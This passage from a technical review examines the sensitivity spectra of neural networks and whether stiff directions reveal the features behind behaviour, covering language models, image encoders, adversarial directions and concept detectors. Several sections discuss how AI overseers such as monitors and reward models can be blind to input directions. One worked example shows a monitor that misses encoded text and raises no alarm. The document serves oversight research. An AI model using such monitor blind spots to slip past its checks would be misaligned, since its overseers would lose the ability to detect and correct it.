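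At layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, the effective rank is low even in the worst case, at about four directions out of 4,096. At layer 27, it could be as high as 7% of the dimensions. Wang and colleagues write that the top 50 directions capture essentially all of the sensitivity. Their numbers establish this only for the earlier layers, but it is probably close to true for the later ones too, because steeply falling eigenvalues are unlikely to level off at exactly the 50th.

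The published medians also leave out cases that failed or gave unusable numbers. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, 93 of 150 cases remained.

The eigenvalues of these two models fall by 3.5 to 5 orders of magnitude over 50 directions, so the spectra are not flat. The approximation does not separate the other 4,046 eigenvalues, so the spectra could be either sloppy or low-rank.

### Power laws in four other language models

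Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the singular values of their Jacobians from the middle layer to the last. In a power law, the kth value is proportional to 1/kᵃ for some exponent a. So the eigenvalues of JᵀJ also follow a power law, with twice the exponent.

Sloppy and power-law spectra both cover a wide range without a gap, but on a log scale the values in a sloppy spectrum are evenly spaced, while those in a power law are far apart at the top and crowded further down. In a power law, the values fall by the same factor from the 1st to the 10th as from the 10th to the 100th. In a sloppy spectrum, the second fall covers ten times as many powers of ten as the first, because it takes 90 equal steps instead of nine.

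The top of GPT-2 small's spectrum also resembles a power law. If its 768 eigenvalues were proportional to 1/k¹·⁵, the entropy effective rank would be 18 and the participation ratio 5.4, close to the values at layer 3. If they were proportional to 1/k, the two measures would be 152 and 32, not far from those at layer 11. But the measured eigenvalues fall by a factor of more than a million over the 768 directions, while the first power law falls by a factor of only about 21,000 and the second by 768. A power law can therefore describe only the stiffest directions of GPT-2 small, and the eigenvalues of the sloppier ones must fall faster.

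The same could be true of the four models that Ostrow and colleagues studied. They kept only the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, 2% to 4% of the total, and set aside the rest as possibly noisy. A power-law fit to the top of a spectrum does not rule out an evenly spaced tail or a sudden drop to zero. It is therefore also unknown whether these models pass the strict test, though the values that Ostrow and colleagues measured count somewhat against even spacing.

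Two other choices make these spectra hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues. First, Ostrow and colleagues measured plain distance between activations, so a change in the final activations counts fully even if it hardly affects the model's prediction. Second, they measured the effect on the following token. These language models are all transformers, in which a change to one token can reach a later one only through attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions. At its own token, the change also carries forward directly, because each layer adds to the existing activations. This could make the spectrum flatter when the effect is measured at the same token.

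### Detached Jacobians

Golden's spectra start at the token embeddings, the read point closest to the prompt. They cover models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Golden describes the spectra as extremely low-rank. However, Golden computed them from a "detached" Jacobian, which differs from the ordinary one.

Detaching means treating some of the quantities that a network computes from its input as if they were constants. Golden froze three kinds:

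- the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others
- the divisor that each normalization step uses to rescale the activations
- the gates in the activation functions, which control how much of each signal passes through

With these held at their values for one particular prompt, the remaining operations are all additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The model's final activations then equal a sum of token embeddings, each multiplied by a matrix. The sum Golden computed matched the model's real output to about one part in a million at standard precision. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output this way, because the real network isn't linear.

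The Swish function, which many of these models use, is a small example of the difference between the detached and ordinary derivatives. It multiplies its input x by a gate, sigmoid(x), which lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The detached derivative treats the gate as fixed, so it equals 0.881, and multiplying it by x gives the exact output. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, because increasing x also increases the gate. If x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the detached derivative predicts a rise of only 0.088.

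The detached Jacobian therefore describes how the model built its output from the input, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts what happens when the input changes. A direction can be sloppy under one and stiff under the other. Normalization, for example, divides a vector by its own size, so making the vector 10% longer has no effect on the result. The ordinary Jacobian of this step has a null direction along the vector, but the detached Jacobian treats the divisor as fixed and so predicts that the result will also grow by 10%. The opposite error is more worrying for safety. Because the detached Jacobian leaves out changes in attention, a small edit that has a large effect mainly by shifting the model's attention from one token to another could look harmless.

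Golden also notes that the detached Jacobian holds only at the exact input where it was computed, and would be extremely different at a nearby input. It doesn't measure how the output changes when the input changes, so we can't use its spectrum to decide whether the first claim is true.

"Low-rank" may be too strong even for the detached Jacobian. Golden measured dimensionality by the stable rank, which is the same quantity as the trace effective rank. A low value does not show whether the remaining directions are sloppy or null.

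One of Golden's findings does match the pattern in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-3B, the stable rank fell steadily as more layers separated the embeddings from the output being examined. Wang and colleagues also found fewer dominant directions with more layers in between, though they kept the output fixed and moved the read point.

### Image encoders

Chung and Kim measured sensitivity to pixels in 26 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They estimated the 32 largest singular values of each Jacobian and averaged an effective rank over the images. Four of the encoders illustrate the range of training methods:

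- CLIP learned to match images with their captions.
- DINOv2 learned without labels to give consistent outputs for different views of the same image.
- MAE, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in hidden parts of images.
- Barlow Twins learned to give similar outputs for distorted copies of an image while keeping its output numbers uncorrelated with each other.

In the published spectra, the singular values fall quickly for CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE and slowly for Barlow Twins. The table gives the effective ranks, out of a maximum of 32, of these encoders and of two networks trained to label images.

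| Encoder | Effective rank on photographs | Effective rank on random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (ResNet-50) | 28.8 | 29.4 |
| MAE (ViT-B/16) | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 24.2 | 14.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.8 | 18.3 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt Large | 14.1 | 9.3 |

These numbers are not comparable with those for the language models, because Chung and Kim applied the participation ratio to the singular values instead of their squares, which makes any uneven spectrum look flatter. If CLIP's 32 singular values were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, its score of 20.8 would be about 12 under Wang and colleagues' definition.

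The effective rank also depends on the images. MAE's is almost as high as Barlow Twins' on photographs but far lower on noise, so a single value does not capture how their spectra differ.

Training does not always leave a few input directions dominant. Barlow Twins scores 28.8, and if its singular values were evenly spaced, its 32nd eigenvalue would be only about ten times smaller than its first. For ConvNeXt Large, the same calculation gives a factor of more than 5,000. VICReg and SwAV score as high as Barlow Twins. All three are built on ResNet-50, and none of the other 23 encoders is, so their flat spectra may come from the architecture as well as the training method.

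A spectrum that starts flat can still be sloppy. If 768 eigenvalues were evenly spaced on a log scale across eight powers of ten, they would fall only about twofold over the first 32 directions. That spectrum would look even flatter than that of Barlow Twins, despite being as sloppy as the cell models by the strict test. Chung and Kim did not measure the tail, so the result of the strict test is unknown for all 26 encoders.

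Their comparison with untrained networks is more conclusive. On noise images, the same architectures had an average effective rank of 30.9 out of 32 with random weights and 18.4 after training. The effective rank fell in all 26 encoders, including Barlow Twins, where it fell by 2.5. Training therefore makes the top of the spectrum steeper, whatever the tails look like.

On noise images, the effective rank of CLIP and DINOv2 collapsed between the fifth and eighth blocks of layers, with DINOv2's rank briefly dropping to about four before partly recovering. MAE's rank stayed high until its final projection layer, and Barlow Twins' rank stayed high throughout.

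Chung and Kim tested whether each of 26 encoders could match images by the arrangement of their shapes when the colors differed. Encoders with higher effective rank tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Barlow Twins chose correctly in 44.6% of trials and CLIP in 13.8%.

The closest evidence for image classifiers comes from the four supervised networks. Two of them have the lowest effective ranks on photographs, 14.1 for ConvNeXt Large and 14.9 for the larger ViT. However, Chung and Kim measured the internal representation that a classifier's decision is based on, not the class probabilities. Converting this representation to probabilities could make the spectrum even steeper, since that step discards every change that doesn't affect the choice between classes.

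### The first claim and the unmeasured read points

The language models in these studies, and most of the image encoders, are much more sensitive in some input directions than in others, so that part of the first claim is well supported. There is less evidence for the stricter part, that the eigenvalues spread evenly over many powers of ten. The only complete spectrum comes from a small model released in 2019, tested on passages chosen for their predictable next word, and its eigenvalues are not evenly spaced. It would be safer to describe the measured spectra as "steep, with no known cutoff" than as "sloppy".

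The difference between a power law and even spacing is minor for many purposes, since neither has a natural cutoff. The claim about unnoticed movement only requires that many directions have small eigenvalues, not that the eigenvalues be evenly spaced. A low-rank spectrum would, if anything, strengthen the claim, because most directions would then be null rather than merely sloppy.

The bigger problem is that none of these studies reports the spectrum of the ordinary Jacobian at the token embeddings, even though someone who attacks a chatbot can change only its prompt. Cavanagh and colleagues came closest. For each of 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, they computed how strongly the model responds along 50 directions, each corresponding to a change of one token. This gives the sensitivity to 50 realistic edits, out of thousands of input dimensions. They state that they did not measure how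 sensitivity is spread among the active directions, but they point to the results of Wang and colleagues as a sign that it is concentrated. Those results are for activations inside the network, and the layers before that point could make the spread different at the input.

Spectra for whole replies are also missing. All of the language-model measurements are for a single token, and summing the sensitivity matrices over the tokens of a long reply could raise many of the small eigenvalues.

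None of the four studies measured an overseer. For a reward model or a monitor that outputs a single score, the useful measurement would be the AGOP spectrum over a large set of prompts or answers, which would show whether the overseer responds to many features or only a few. Until someone measures this, the spectra of language models and image encoders are only indirect evidence about how much an overseer ignores.

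## Why the spectra have this shape

Steep input spectra could come from the data, the training process, the output or the network's layers. Researchers have proved results about each possible cause, but mostly for simplified networks, and much of the evidence on data concerns parameters rather than inputs.

### Sloppy data

The correlation matrix of a dataset is the average of xxᵀ over its inputs x. Its eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along different directions. For example, neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, so photographs differ far more in overall brightness than in fine checkerboard patterns. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) computed these eigenvalues for small photographs, 16-token passages of text and one-second recordings of birds. All three spectra drop sharply at first and then spread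 almost evenly over many powers of ten. The text spectrum may partly reflect BERT, a trained language model, because the team used its activations to represent each passage.

The parameters of trained networks show a similar pattern. Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), examined image classifiers. The spectrum of the parameters' Fisher information was like that of the data in a network trained on photographs, but it fell at a different rate in one trained on handwritten digits. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports a spectrum spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale in a network with about 270,000 parameters.

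Experiments with artificial inputs suggest that the data give the spectra this shape. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reports that replacing images of digits with random patterns changed the spectrum of the loss's curvature in the same architecture. Mao's thesis varied the data more systematically, using inputs of 200 random numbers with variances proportional to e^(−ci), where i runs from 1 to 200, and labels from a randomly weighted network. With c = 0.001, the largest variance was only 1.2 times the smallest, and the parameter spectrum was flat after an initial drop. With c = 0.1, the largest variance was about 440 million times the smallest, and the spectrum kept falling, by about three orders of magnitude.

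Mao also proved that the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues cannot exceed a limit proportional to the total variance of the inputs. If we treat each layer separately, the spectrum of the activations entering a layer limits the spectrum of that layer's parameters in a similar way. There is no general proof that sloppy inputs lead to sloppy activations, only proofs for special cases.

The linear model f(x) = w·x shows how the data affect parameter sensitivity and input sensitivity differently. Its derivative with respect to the weights is x, so the parameters' sensitivity matrix, averaged over the data, is the data's correlation matrix. Sloppy data therefore make the parameters sloppy even before training. The model's derivative with respect to the input is w, so the data can shape the input sensitivity only through training.

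Mao and colleagues show how this can happen by analyzing linear models. Under gradient descent, the error along a data direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ at each step, where α is the step size. Suppose α is 0.5 and two directions have eigenvalues of 1 and one millionth. After 1,000 steps, the error along the first direction is essentially zero, but 99.95% of the error along the second remains, because the weight along that direction has hardly moved from its starting value.

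Mao and colleagues used this equation to prove limits on how many dimensions the predictions explore during training. The number depends on how sloppy the data are, how large the initial weights are compared with the correct ones, and how long training lasts. They were trying to explain an observation in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023), which recorded about 150,000 snapshots of image classifiers with different architectures and training methods. Fifty dimensions, out of a possible 450,000, captured 98% of the structure in the distances between the snapshots' predictions. Since the networks had little in common except the task, the data are a plausible explanation. Both results describe how predictions move during training, not how a finished model responds to its input.

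### Training and the Neural Feature Ansatz

A layer with weight matrix W turns a step v into a step with squared length vᵀWᵀWv, so WᵀW describes which directions the layer amplifies. The AGOP describes which directions affect the final output. According to the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture based on experiments, training makes WᵀW proportional to some power of the AGOP. The layer would then amplify most strongly the directions that most affect the output.

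*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* proves this for networks made only of linear layers. If the layers start out balanced, meaning that neighboring layers amplify matching directions equally, idealized gradient descent keeps them balanced. The AGOP of a network with L layers then equals (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, brings networks that start out unbalanced ever closer to this relation.

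The exponent L makes the spectrum steeper in deeper networks, so a modest imbalance in each layer becomes a large one overall. In a five-layer network, if one eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ is ten times another, the corresponding eigenvalues of the AGOP differ by a factor of 100,000.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. In one test, the inputs varied equally in all 20 dimensions, but the correct answer depended on only five directions. After training with weight decay, the first-layer weights lay mostly along those five directions, and this pattern was clearer with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

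The ansatz can also fail for a network that fits its target function perfectly. One example is the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs spread evenly around zero. The simplest network that computes it has one unit for each input, and its WᵀW has two equal eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of its AGOP are 3/4 and 1/4, because both inputs are active together a quarter of the time. These remain unequal when raised to any positive power, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW.

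Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the conjecture with a relation that they could prove. Their starting point is that the gradient of the training loss, including the weight-decay penalty, is zero once training has converged. For a layer with inputs hᵢ, this means that

W = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ,

where n is the number of examples, λ the strength of the weight decay and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on example i. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives their formula for WᵀW.

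This equation also shows how sloppy data can produce sloppy inputs. The layer's response to a direction v is Wv = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢ(hᵢ·v). If the training inputs have no component along v, every term is zero, and v is a null direction of the layer. If they have only a small component, the response is at most proportional to the typical size of hᵢ·v. The same bound applies to the whole network, up to a constant factor, if the input reaches the rest of the network only through this layer.

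The limit is loose when weight decay is weak, and it holds only at convergence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the formula for WᵀW correlated poorly with the actual weights for most of training and matched them closely only near the end. The formula may not describe a large model whose developers stop training before convergence.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the ansatz usually works. For a family of simpler models, they wrote the AGOP and their own matrix as sums over the same pairs of training examples, each weighted by a different measure of similarity. In a model trained on modular arithmetic, the two measures were almost exactly proportional. But they also constructed a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. One in 100,000 inputs was a random combination of 0, 1 and 2, and all the others were (1, 1, 0, 0). They trained a small network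 on this data and compared each matrix with WᵀW, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Their matrix scored 0.994 and the AGOP less than 0.068. They proved that suitable choices of the data and weight decay can push the AGOP's score arbitrarily close to zero.

The AGOP fails here because it measures the slope at the inputs in the data. At (1, 1, 0, 0), the target has a slope of 0.02 along x₁ and x₂ and zero along x₃ and x₄, so the AGOP makes x₁ and x₂ look more important. But raising x₃ and x₄ from 0 to 2 raises the target by 4, whereas raising x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 2 raises it by only 0.06. The network's weights reflect the strong interaction between x₃ and x₄, which it learned from the rare examples. Someone relying on the AGOP would wrongly conclude that the network mostly ignores these two inputs.

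Even a good fit does not determine a model's sensitivities. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* compares the function x₂ with x₂ + (1/n)cos(n²x₁). For n = 10, the two never differ by more than 0.1. The first does not depend on x₁, so x₁ is a null direction. In the second, x₁ is the stiff direction, with an average squared slope of about 50, compared with 1 along x₂.

### Few answers, or one likely answer

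At a single input, every network provably has fewer active directions than classes. A language model has tens of thousands of possible answers, but most are usually very unlikely, which also limits its sensitivity.

The output metric H = diag(p) − ppᵀ limits how many directions can be stiff. By a standard theorem, the kth largest eigenvalue of H lies between the kth and (k + 1)th largest probabilities. If the most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, the eigenvalues of H also fall roughly tenfold at each step. The kth eigenvalue of G cannot exceed the kth eigenvalue of H times the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. A peaked prediction therefore makes it hard for G to have more than a few stiff directions, whatever the rest of the network does.

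Confidence also lowers the whole spectrum. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) trained a wide network to distinguish two classes and found that the largest Fisher eigenvalue of its parameters fell toward zero as the predictions became more certain. When they left out the softmax and measured changes in the logits instead, the largest eigenvalue stayed the same.

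The output cannot be the only cause, though. Ostrow et al. and Chung and Kim measured plain distances between activations, which do not depend on the output probabilities, and still found uneven spectra in most models.

### Layers with random weights

An untrained network can already have a distorted sensitivity matrix. Karakida and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks with random weights, random inputs and a fixed number of outputs. In the AGOP of a single output with respect to the inputs and all the activations, the average eigenvalue falls in proportion to 1/width as the layers become wider, while the largest stays about the same.

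The spectra have this shape partly because a single output has only one active direction at each input. One eigenvalue still dominates after averaging over many inputs because the gradients at different inputs point in partly similar directions, so their common part adds up while the rest spreads across many directions. For example, if the gradients at 1,000 inputs all have length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0.5, the AGOP has one eigenvalue of about 0.5 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.0005.

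This spectrum is distorted but not sloppy, because it has a clear gap between one large eigenvalue for each output and many much smaller ones. In experiments, the softmax spread out the large eigenvalues, which makes the gap less distinct. The theorem also covers shallow networks, so depth does not cause the distortion. Depth affects the spectrum separately, through the product of the layers' matrices, as in the linear networks above.

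Observations of real architectures before training are mixed. Mao found that the average outer product of the loss gradients with respect to a layer's activations, a close relative of the AGOP, had a similar spectrum before and after training. But in Chung and Kim's image encoders, the top of the spectrum started almost flat and steepened with training. The results are compatible because Mao averaged over a dataset, while Chung and Kim measured each image separately. Chung and Kim's result suggests that training shapes the spectra at individual inputs more than the layered structure alone does.

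### Learned and untested insensitivity

A model may learn to ignore an input direction that varied in the training data but did not affect the correct output. It may also be insensitive to a direction that hardly varied, because training barely tested its response to that direction. Both cases look the same in the sensitivity matrix, but only the first gives any reason to expect that the direction will not matter on new data.

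A linear regression with two features shows the difference. Suppose a monitor uses a message's length and amount of encoded text to score how dangerous it is. Both features have mean zero, and they are uncorrelated. In the training data, length has a standard deviation of 1 and encoded text has a standard deviation of 0.01. The correct score is 0.02 times the length plus 2 times the amount of encoded text.

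Training minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. For a feature with variance s² and correct weight w, the learned weight is ws²/(s² + 0.01). The new data in the table are messages in which both features have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Length | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Correct weight | 0.02 | 2 |
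| Typical contribution to the correct score in training | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Learned weight | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Typical error on new data | 0.0002 | 1.98 |

The learned weights are identical, so the monitor is equally insensitive to both features. On new data, however, its insensitivity to encoded text causes errors 10,000 times as large as those caused by its insensitivity to the other feature. If the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 1, a message with one unit of encoded text should score 2, but the monitor gives it 0.02 and raises no alarm.

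Adding training messages with more varied amounts of encoded text would help, but adding more data of the same kind would not, because the penalty would still outweigh the tiny variation in encoded text. If encoded text also had a standard deviation of 1 in training, the monitor would learn a weight of 1.98 for it.

Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem. In Mao's experiments with artificial data, networks that fitted sloppy training data perfectly also did well on held-out examples. Those examples came from the same distribution, so they too varied little along the directions that hardly varied in training.

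Whether an untested direction ends up stiff or sloppy depends on the starting weights, the penalty and the length of training, as well as on what the direction means. The monitor ignores encoded text because the penalty pulls its weight on that input toward zero. If that weight started at 5 and there were no penalty, it would still be about 4.97 after 200 gradient steps with a step size of 0.5, and the monitor would overreact to encoded text.

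One can tell the two kinds of insensitivity apart by comparing the sensitivity matrix with the variance of the training data. A sloppy direction along which the training data varies little is suspect. This check would flag encoded text, as well as x₃ and x₄ in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' example. But high variance does not prove that a direction is safe to ignore, because the direction may matter only in combination with something the training data lacked. For example, message length could vary widely among ordinary messages without mattering in any of them, yet matter in messages that contain encoded text.

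## What stiff directions reveal about the features behind behavior

The second claim is that stiff directions reveal the features behind a model's behavior. A feature can be any pattern in the data that helps a model reach the right answer, or a concept a person would recognize. The difference is clearest in image models, because people can look at the directions and judge them.

### Showing stiff and sloppy directions to people

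If an image model resembles human vision, people should easily notice a small change along its stiffest direction and hardly notice one along its sloppiest. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They treated each model's outputs as having Gaussian noise, so the sensitivity matrix was JᵀJ. The eigen-distortions are its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

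To avoid storing the matrix, they started with random noise and repeatedly multiplied it by the matrix, rescaling each time, until only the stiffest direction remained. They then subtracted the largest eigenvalue from every diagonal entry and repeated the procedure. This shift made the smallest eigenvalue the furthest from zero, so this time the sloppiest direction remained.

They did this for six photographs. In each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials at different strengths, the team estimated the person's threshold, the strength at which they would be right 75% of the time. A model's score was the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the sloppy threshold to the stiff threshold. The score would be zero if both distortions were equally visible, and 2.3 if people needed a distortion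 ten times as strong along the sloppy direction.

Ten people viewed distortions from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognize objects. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deep ones. People generally found the sloppy directions easier to see the deeper the layer, so the deep layers were insensitive to changes that people noticed. The stiff directions also became easier to see with depth, so they don't explain the deep layers' worse predictions. The deepest layer has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so it must have null directions. Many directions then tie for sloppiest, and the procedure returns an arbitrary one.

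Nineteen people then viewed distortions from models that the team had fitted to human ratings of damaged images. A generic four-layer network with 436,908 parameters predicted ratings of new images with a correlation of 0.86, and a 12-parameter model that imitates an early stage of human vision reached 0.82. On the eigen-distortion test, however, the small model did much better than the generic network, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16. Even a simplified version of the small model, with a correlation of only 0.74, beat the generic network and every layer of VGG16. The successful models all adjust their responses for local brightness or contrast, as the eye does.

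This failure did not show up in an ordinary test on held-out ratings. An overseer could likewise agree with people on typical cases but be insensitive to changes they would notice. The experiment covers only two directions per model and image, though. A later method called principal distortions looks instead for the changes on which models disagree most.

### The features that image classifiers use

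The directions in which an image classifier is easiest to fool are largely the ones it uses to classify. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for directions along which the boundary between one class and the others curves most sharply, averaged over many images. They then reduced each image to its components along a chosen set of directions. The network could often classify almost as well as before with a fairly small number of highly curved directions, while the same number of flat directions was far less useful. Steps along the flattest directions had no visible effect on the class scores over a wide range.

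Curvature is different from slope, so these are not quite stiff directions. But Jetley and colleagues found the same pattern with a method much closer to the AGOP. They used DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips a classification, and extracted the main directions from many of its attacks. Each attack points roughly along the gradient of the difference between two class scores. When they confined DeepFool to a subset of these directions, its changes were small if the subset was useful for classification and large otherwise.

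This overlap makes the weakness hard to remove. Jetley and colleagues shrank images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early image classifier. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 100% to 42%, but it also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 58% to 48%. Attacks ten times as strong succeeded 88% of the time, and their magnitude was still less than 2% of the image's.

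People could make little sense of the directions. One direction for the class "frog" is a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes. Adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network classify the deer as a frog, and it has much the same effect on any other image. The pattern helps the network classify real photographs, so it is a feature in the statistical sense, but people see nothing froglike in it.

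In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) changed the training data to find out where stiff directions come from. They measured the margin, which is the length of the shortest step that changes the predicted class when the step must stay within a chosen set of directions. A small margin roughly corresponds to a stiff direction, although the margin measures the distance to a class change and stiffness measures how quickly the output changes at the starting point.

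The first experiment used artificial data in which only one of 100 directions predicted the class and the rest were noise. After training, the median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in the space spanned by three random directions perpendicular to it. When the three random directions didn't have to be perpendicular, the margin was 28, because they overlapped slightly with the informative one. Testing a model along random directions can therefore hide most of the contrast between stiff and sloppy directions.

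Nobody knows in advance which directions in real photographs are informative, so the team tested spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. When the team swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the same architecture again, the margins largely swapped too, so they must depend on the data.

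For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the margins were similar at all frequencies. A new network trained on images without the high frequencies became insensitive to them, yet its accuracy on the original images was only about three percentage points lower. The network trained on the original images got only 27% of the filtered ones right, so it had come to depend on fine detail even though a network could classify the images almost as well without it.

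These are the strongest results in favor of the second claim, because changing a feature of the data changed the sensitivities. But a direction can be sloppy and still carry good information. In another artificial dataset, either of two directions was enough to separate the classes. The classes differed by a small offset along one direction and alternated in wide stripes along the other. When the offset was below 0.2, the network barely used it and relied on the stripes. When it was above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to using only the offset. A monitor could likewise fail to use a reliable warning sign because another one was enough during training.

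Adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training images so that a network learns to resist them, can also make the network insensitive in unexpected directions. In experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the attacks on CIFAR-10 images were mostly low-frequency, but the margins grew most at high frequencies.

### Concept vectors from a detector

Researchers often look for features in language models by training a small detector on the activations. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used the AGOP of such a detector in a four-step method to find directions for concepts such as dishonesty or poetic style.

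1. Collect prompts with and without the concept, and record the last token's activations at each layer. As few as 64 labeled prompts can be enough.
2. At each layer, fit a predictor that scores new activations by their similarity to the labeled ones.
3. Compute the AGOP of this predictor with respect to the activations. Use it to redefine similarity so that differences along stiff directions count for more, then refit the predictor. Repeat this a few times.
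4. Take the top eigenvectors of the final AGOP as the concept vectors.

Step 3 builds in by design the link between AGOP and learned weights that the Neural Feature Ansatz conjectures for ordinary networks.

To detect a concept, they measured the activations along the concept vectors at every layer and passed the results to a final classifier. The table compares the best detectors that used the AGOP with the best purely linear ones and with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was given the text itself. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. The first three rows use activations from Llama-3.1-8B and the last three from Llama-3.3-70B.

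| Test | What it asks for | Measure | Best with AGOP | Best linear | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | False answers | Accuracy | 93.8% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
| FAVA | False statements in a passage | Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild | Type of question likely to cause false answers | Accuracy | 70.2% | 68.6% | 46.2% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests | F1 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
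| ToxicChat | Toxic messages | F1 | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | Untruthful answers | F1 | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.899 |

Detectors that use activations usually beat GPT-4o by a wide margin, but most of that advantage comes from the activations rather than the AGOP. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the gap between the AGOP and linear detectors is smaller than the variation between test splits.

Llama-3.1-8B itself was right only 60% of the time when asked directly about the HaluEval answers. In *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, UC San Diego's press release about the revised study, the researchers conclude that "the models know more than they express in responses." That is plausible, but the detector also learned from thousands of labeled examples, which may contain patterns that reveal the labels but are unrelated to the model's knowledge.

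Steering along a direction tests more directly whether the language model uses it. Beaglehole and colleagues added the top concept vector to the activations at each layer as the model wrote. For example, they asked for a Python program and steered the model toward JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the resulting programs, and the AGOP vectors did best overall. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of highest variance, produced no valid programs. All the methods steered about equally well between human languages.

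It is surprising that this works, because the AGOP describes the detector's sensitivity, not the language model's. Suppose a concept raises one activation, x₁, by 1 and leaves another, x₂, unchanged, while random noise adds the same amount to both. The best detector computes x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels. Its stiff direction therefore raises x₁ and lowers x₂ equally, even though the concept has no effect on x₂. If the rest of the language model depends only on x₁ + x₂, moving the activations in this direction has no effect on the model's output.

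Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider it an open question why directions that detect a concept so often steer it too. Until someone answers that question, researchers need to test whether each concept vector steers the model before treating it as part of how the model works.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is computed from the language model's own sensitivities, so it needs no detector or labeled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). At each layer, they took the Jacobian from one token's activations to the final activations of that token and all later ones, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying this mean Jacobian by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

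The lens vector for "spider" is roughly the direction in which a small step most raises the logit for "spider", on average, at the current position or later in the text. It is the stiff direction of a single averaged output. To read an activation, one scores it against all the lens vectors and lists the highest-scoring words.

The words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," the word "spider" shows up at intermediate layers. To test whether this affects the answer, the team swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, such a swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and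 Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other directions that carry the same concept worked equally well. They computed a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this vector into a part built from a few lens vectors and a remainder, then tried swapping each part separately. In one experiment they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and in the other they asked it two-step questions.

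| | Naming the item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens part's share of the concept vector's variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping whole lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping only the lens part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping only the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, success meant getting the new item into the model's five most likely outputs. For the two-step questions, the new answer had to rank first. The remainder holds most of the variance but has much less influence than the lens part. The last row suggests that even this influence comes mostly from changing the lens part at later layers.

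The same pattern holds for activations as a whole. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would.

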